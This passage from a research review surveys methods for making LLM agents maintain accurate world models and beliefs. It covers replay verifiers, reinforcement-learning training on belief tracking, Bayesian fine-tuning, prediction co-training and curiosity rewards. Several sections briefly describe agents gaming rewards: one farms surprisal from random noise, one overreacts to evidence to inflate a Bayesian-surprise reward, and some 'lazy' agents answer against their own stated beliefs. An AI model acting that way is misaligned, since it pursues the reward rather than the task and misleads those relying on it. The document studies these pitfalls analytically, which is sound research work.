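Looking for reasons against the action made no difference unless the agent committed to them first. This fits the earlier point that someone who chooses a statistical test after seeing the data can get almost any result. An agent that thinks of doubts as it goes can choose ones it already expects to dismiss. Refutation's 5.6-point advantage in the left column is not very reliable, because BlackSwan's score varied by about 3 points between runs in a similar test.

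The extra checks are expensive. On three of four models, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as ReAct but cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much. It rejected 54 per cent of the actions it checked, compared with 8 per cent for ACCORD, but its rejections were selective. It rejected the action that would end the task in 20.7 per cent of the tasks that eventually failed and 2.9 per cent of those that succeeded, a d′ of about 1.1. ACCORD's figures were 1.8 and 4.1 per cent, a d′ of about −0.4. These d′ values are only a rough guide, because some of the rejections in successful tasks may have prevented failure.

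BlackSwan finds mistaken beliefs before they cause a failure, which is better than learning from the failure. But it has no step for saving what the agent learned, so the agent might have to rediscover next week that the tracking page is often out of date.

### Replaying the past

An agent that writes its world model as a program can keep the model and test it against everything it has seen. Rodionov's first agent for the ARC-AGI-3 games did this, and with GPT-5.5 it scored 58.1 per cent on the 25 public games. The agent combined a program, repeated simplification and checks against past observations, so the score does not show which of these mattered.

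*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) therefore compared four versions of a simpler agent. The first kept its world model as text notes. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated the game. The third also received regular prompts to simplify that program by replacing special cases with general rules. The fourth had all of this plus a verifier, and had to write its program to a fixed template. All four could run code at any time.

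The verifier rebuilds the starting position of each recorded attempt and feeds the recorded actions into the agent's program. After every action, the predicted screen must match the recorded one in all 4,096 cells. A repair fails if it corrects the latest wrong prediction but breaks an earlier one. If the agent cannot explain a visual detail, it can write in the correct value by hand, but the verifier reports a warning each time, so the failure stays on record as unexplained. The prompt describes such fixes as "modeling debt".

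| Model and reasoning effort | Text notes | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

These scores are far above the 0.43 per cent that GPT-5.5 got in ARC Prize's own test, partly because the public games are easier and partly because the agents could keep files and run code.

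The verified version scored highest in all four settings, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as text notes, by a weighted count. Writing a false theory as a program can make it more precise without making it more accurate. Programs that weren't verified did not reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 they did worse than text notes.

Each version played each game only once per setting, so luck could explain the smaller differences. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verified agent scored 4.8 on a game where verified agents scored 48 to 100 in the other settings. A score of 100 there would have raised its average by 3.8 points, more than its 2.3-point lead over the text-notes version. The verified version also received templates and helper programs that the others lacked, so we can't credit its advantage to replay alone.

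Rodionov then tested text notes and the verified version with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra high effort, the verified agent completed all 183 levels and the agent with text notes completed all but five. At maximum effort, both completed every level, with scores of 98.8 and 96.0, and the verified agent used 3.4 times as many resources. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so it may have seen material about them in training. The result still suggests that a strong enough model can succeed in these games without compulsory checks. Such a model may also write its own checks, as GPT-6 Astra later did.

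The purchasing agent's program should give each parcel a probability of being late, and the verifier should compare the old and new programs by their total surprisal, preferably on parcels that neither program was written to fit. Exact replay would not suit this agent. If 2 of its last 100 parcels were late, a program with special cases for parcels 57 and 81 would reproduce the record perfectly but would not help predict whether parcel 101 will be late.

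Replay also cannot distinguish between two programs that both fit the past data, such as one in which customs causes the delays and one in which the distant warehouse does. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes agents that keep several competing causal models and revise them as they run new experiments.

### Training a model to hold the right belief

A harness has to impose its checks on every run, but training could teach a model to make them without a harness. Xu and colleagues tried such training with BeliefTrack, the test in which a model lists every explanation that still fits the evidence. Besides a task about faults in a circuit, BeliefTrack has one based on a classic psychology experiment. The model sees sets of three numbers, learns whether each set obeys a hidden rule, and lists the candidate rules that remain possible.

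The test measures three kinds of failure. A model may change its list when new evidence adds nothing, fail to change it when an earlier observation is corrected, or change it in response to irrelevant text, such as flattery about its answer, an appeal to authority or a claim that time is short.

For training, Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The reward was

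number of explanations on both lists / number of explanations on either list

where the two lists are the model's and the correct one. If only fault C is possible and the model answers "C or F", it gets 1/2. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B failed. As before, one error in three attempts counts as a failure.

| Version of the model | Rules: should hold | Rules: should revise | Rules: should ignore | Circuits: should hold | Circuits: should revise | Circuits: should ignore |
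|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 60% | 84% | 43% | 63% | 95% |
| With instructions for tracking beliefs | 49% | 69% | 81% | 47% | 64% | 81% |
| Trained on rules | 6% | 8% | 19% | 20% | 21% | 35% |
| Trained on circuits | 31% | 34% | 42% | 12% | 16% | 16% |

The instructions told the model to keep a list of valid evidence, recheck every explanation and ignore everything else, which is what the task requires. They hardly helped, and sometimes made performance worse. Training helped a great deal, even on the task the model had not trained on. It also made the model better at ignoring irrelevant text, although none of the training examples contained any.

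This is better transfer than Park and colleagues found when they trained models to handle withdrawn statements. In their work, training on one task improved the others by only a few points. But BeliefTrack's two tasks have the same form. In both, the model removes items from a short list, and the prompt labels each correction. Xu and colleagues also warn that a model trained to filter its context may come to ignore feedback it should accept.

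Their reward pays for having the correct list, whether or not it has just changed. A reward for revision alone would teach a bad habit. Suppose a trainer gives 1 point for each justified revision and takes away c points for each unjustified one. The model earns most by revising whenever the probability that its current belief is wrong exceeds

c / (1 + c)

Suppose a model in training is penalised c times as much for revising a correct belief as for keeping a wrong one. It should then revise only when the probability that its belief is wrong exceeds c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50 per cent when c = 1 and 80 per cent when c = 4. When c = 0, the model should revise after every surprise, however weak the evidence. A trainer who leaves out cases where the model should keep its belief has in effect set c to zero.

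Another approach is to train a model on the conclusions a good reasoner would reach. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on the outputs of an ideal Bayesian with one trained on the true answers. The first came close to Bayesian behaviour, but the second fell short. The earlier example illustrates the difference in training. After one late parcel, the right conclusion is a 20 per cent chance that the supplier has switched. A model trained on the ideal Bayesian's outputs is given that figure directly, while a model trained on true answers is given "switched" in one case and "not switched" in four others, and has to work out the figure from them.

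Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked inside the two networks. The Bayesian-trained one represented the quantities in Bayes' rule and used them, to some extent, in its recommendations. Transferring its internal beliefs to the other network gave that network part of the same advantage. Bayesian training needs a problem simple enough for someone to calculate the Bayesian answer, which rules out most of what a purchasing agent does.

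### Training on what happens next

Agents can get a training signal without a teacher, because every action produces an observation they could have predicted. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) adds this signal to ordinary reinforcement learning. The model learns which actions earn rewards and how to predict what the environment returned after some of them. Training skips the results of highly predictable, repetitive actions because the model learns less from them. In *WMLLM* (2026), the model must predict the consequences of a proposed solution before acting on it, and its prediction error becomes part of the training signal.

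If a world model helps to train an agent, its mistakes can spread to the agent's behaviour. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a safeguard. A separate world model predicts what would follow from several possible actions, and these predictions help to train the agent. The system also carries out some of the alternative actions, and it gives the world model more or less influence depending on how reliable the model's earlier comparisons were. Repeated failed predictions therefore count against the world model even before anyone knows what is wrong with it.

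Better results after prediction training do not prove that an agent has learned how its world works. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) replaced the true next observations with real observations from elsewhere, so agents could not learn the true effects of their actions. Training still increased the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in 64 attempts, even when the reward contained no information about the environment. On VisualWebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, random rewards raised this measure by 14.3 per cent. The trained models considered more actions and got stuck in loops less often, which would help in almost any environment.

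A correct prediction may also be of no use to the agent in making its decision. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* that the next observation may leave out information the agent needs. A purchasing agent could learn to predict the layout of every tracking page and still not know which suppliers are slow. Cai and colleagues started from the decisions their agent had to make, searched its past runs for relevant evidence, and trained it on summaries of that evidence. This worked better than training it to predict the next observation.

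*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test of learning. The tester gives one agent a set of observations, withholds them from an otherwise identical agent, and compares the two agents' errors on new predictions. To see whether the learning lasts, the tester clears the first agent's context but leaves its notes or other stored memory, then measures its errors again. Deleting the stored memory too should remove the improvement. If it doesn't, the agent probably knew the answer already.

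### Saying one thing and doing another

Training can improve a model's stated beliefs without changing its actions. An agent rewarded only for stating accurate probabilities would have no incentive to act on them. Better inference may not improve predictions either. Samanta and colleagues found that larger models were better at inferring hidden facts from a series of clues, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of what would follow.

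*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) addresses this by rewarding the agent's actions. At each turn, the agent writes a line stating its belief, then either gathers more evidence or gives its answer. A simulator calculates what the evidence so far supports and scores the agent's choice against that. In one example, answering too early receives −7.42 whatever belief the agent wrote, while gathering evidence receives 0. A variant also rewards the belief line itself.

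The reward deliberately penalizes answering too soon more than taking an extra step, which brings only a small penalty for the delay. The agent therefore mainly learns not to answer too soon. This suits an agent whose checks are quick, but a purchasing agent that has to order by Friday would need a larger penalty for waiting. Otherwise, it would keep checking the tracking page until the workshop ran out of parts.

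### The trouble with rewarding surprise

Surprises can reveal flaws in a world model, so early research on artificial curiosity rewarded agents for prediction errors. Amayuelas and colleagues describe a difficulty with this approach, known as the noisy TV problem. An agent in front of a screen of random static can never predict the next image, so it can keep receiving the reward forever by watching.

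The purchasing agent could do the same with a supplier whose parcels are late half the time at random. Each parcel has 1 bit of surprisal, compared with an average of 0.14 bits for a supplier whose parcels are late 2 per cent of the time. If the agent's reward were surprisal, it would keep ordering from the erratic supplier long after it had nothing left to learn.

The usual solution is to reward learning instead, measured either by the fall in prediction error or by the information the agent expects to gain. If the agent initially considers every rate of lateness equally likely, the first parcel from the erratic supplier provides 0.28 bits of information about the rate on average. After 100 parcels, half of them late, the next one provides about 0.007 bits, although its surprisal is still 1 bit. By then, the agent would have more to learn elsewhere. But learning progress can be hard to estimate.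 In WorldLLM, a system that Amayuelas and colleagues discuss, rewarding prediction error worked best, and rewarding learning progress did worse for this reason.

Bayesian surprise measures how much an agent's beliefs change, so rewarding it gives the agent nothing for observing random noise that teaches it nothing. But if the reward is calculated from the agent's own beliefs, the agent can get more of it by overreacting to evidence. When the missing parcel raised the probability of a slower service from 1 to 20 per cent, the Bayesian surprise was 0.26 bits. An agent that jumped to 50 per cent on the same evidence would score 0.92 bits.

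*AutoDiscovery* (2025) uses Bayesian surprise to decide which scientific hypotheses to test. A language model rates how likely a hypothesis about a dataset is to be true, the system runs an analysis, and the model rates the hypothesis again. A large change in the rating is rewarded, which steers the search towards similar hypotheses. The reward does not train the language model, so the model cannot learn to overreact to results.

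*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) identifies another weakness in the system. When it prompts for each initial belief, it leaves out what it has already found. After finding that richer people in a dataset live longer, it can count a slightly different form of the same pattern as another surprise.

Agarwal and colleagues asked the language model for its initial beliefs again, this time showing it the 25 most similar earlier findings. They counted a change in belief of at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 as a surprise. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell from 85 to about 53. They describe 37.5 per cent of the original surprises as spurious, but this is a net figure, because 53.5 per cent of the surprises disappeared and new ones equal to 16 per cent of the original number appeared. Some of the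 new ones may have been real discoveries that the earlier findings made seem less likely, and others may have come from findings that misled the model.

Human experts found a similar problem. They judged that earlier findings were relevant to 13 of 44 supposedly surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science, so these might not be real surprises.

When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the reward by calculating surprise from up-to-date beliefs, but changed nothing else, the system found almost the same number of real surprises. It picked at random among the hypotheses available at each point, so it still wasted tests on ones that earlier results had settled. The researchers then made it discard near-duplicates, skip hypotheses on which earlier findings had already changed the model's beliefs, and prefer ones unlike those it had tested. These changes produced about 31 per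 cent more surprises, measured against up-to-date beliefs. The same language model, GPT-5-mini, both filtered the hypotheses and scored the results, so some of the improvement may reflect its own errors.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also skip hypotheses that should be reconsidered when stronger or conflicting evidence appears. For example, a purchasing agent using it might never place the trial order that could show a slow supplier had improved.
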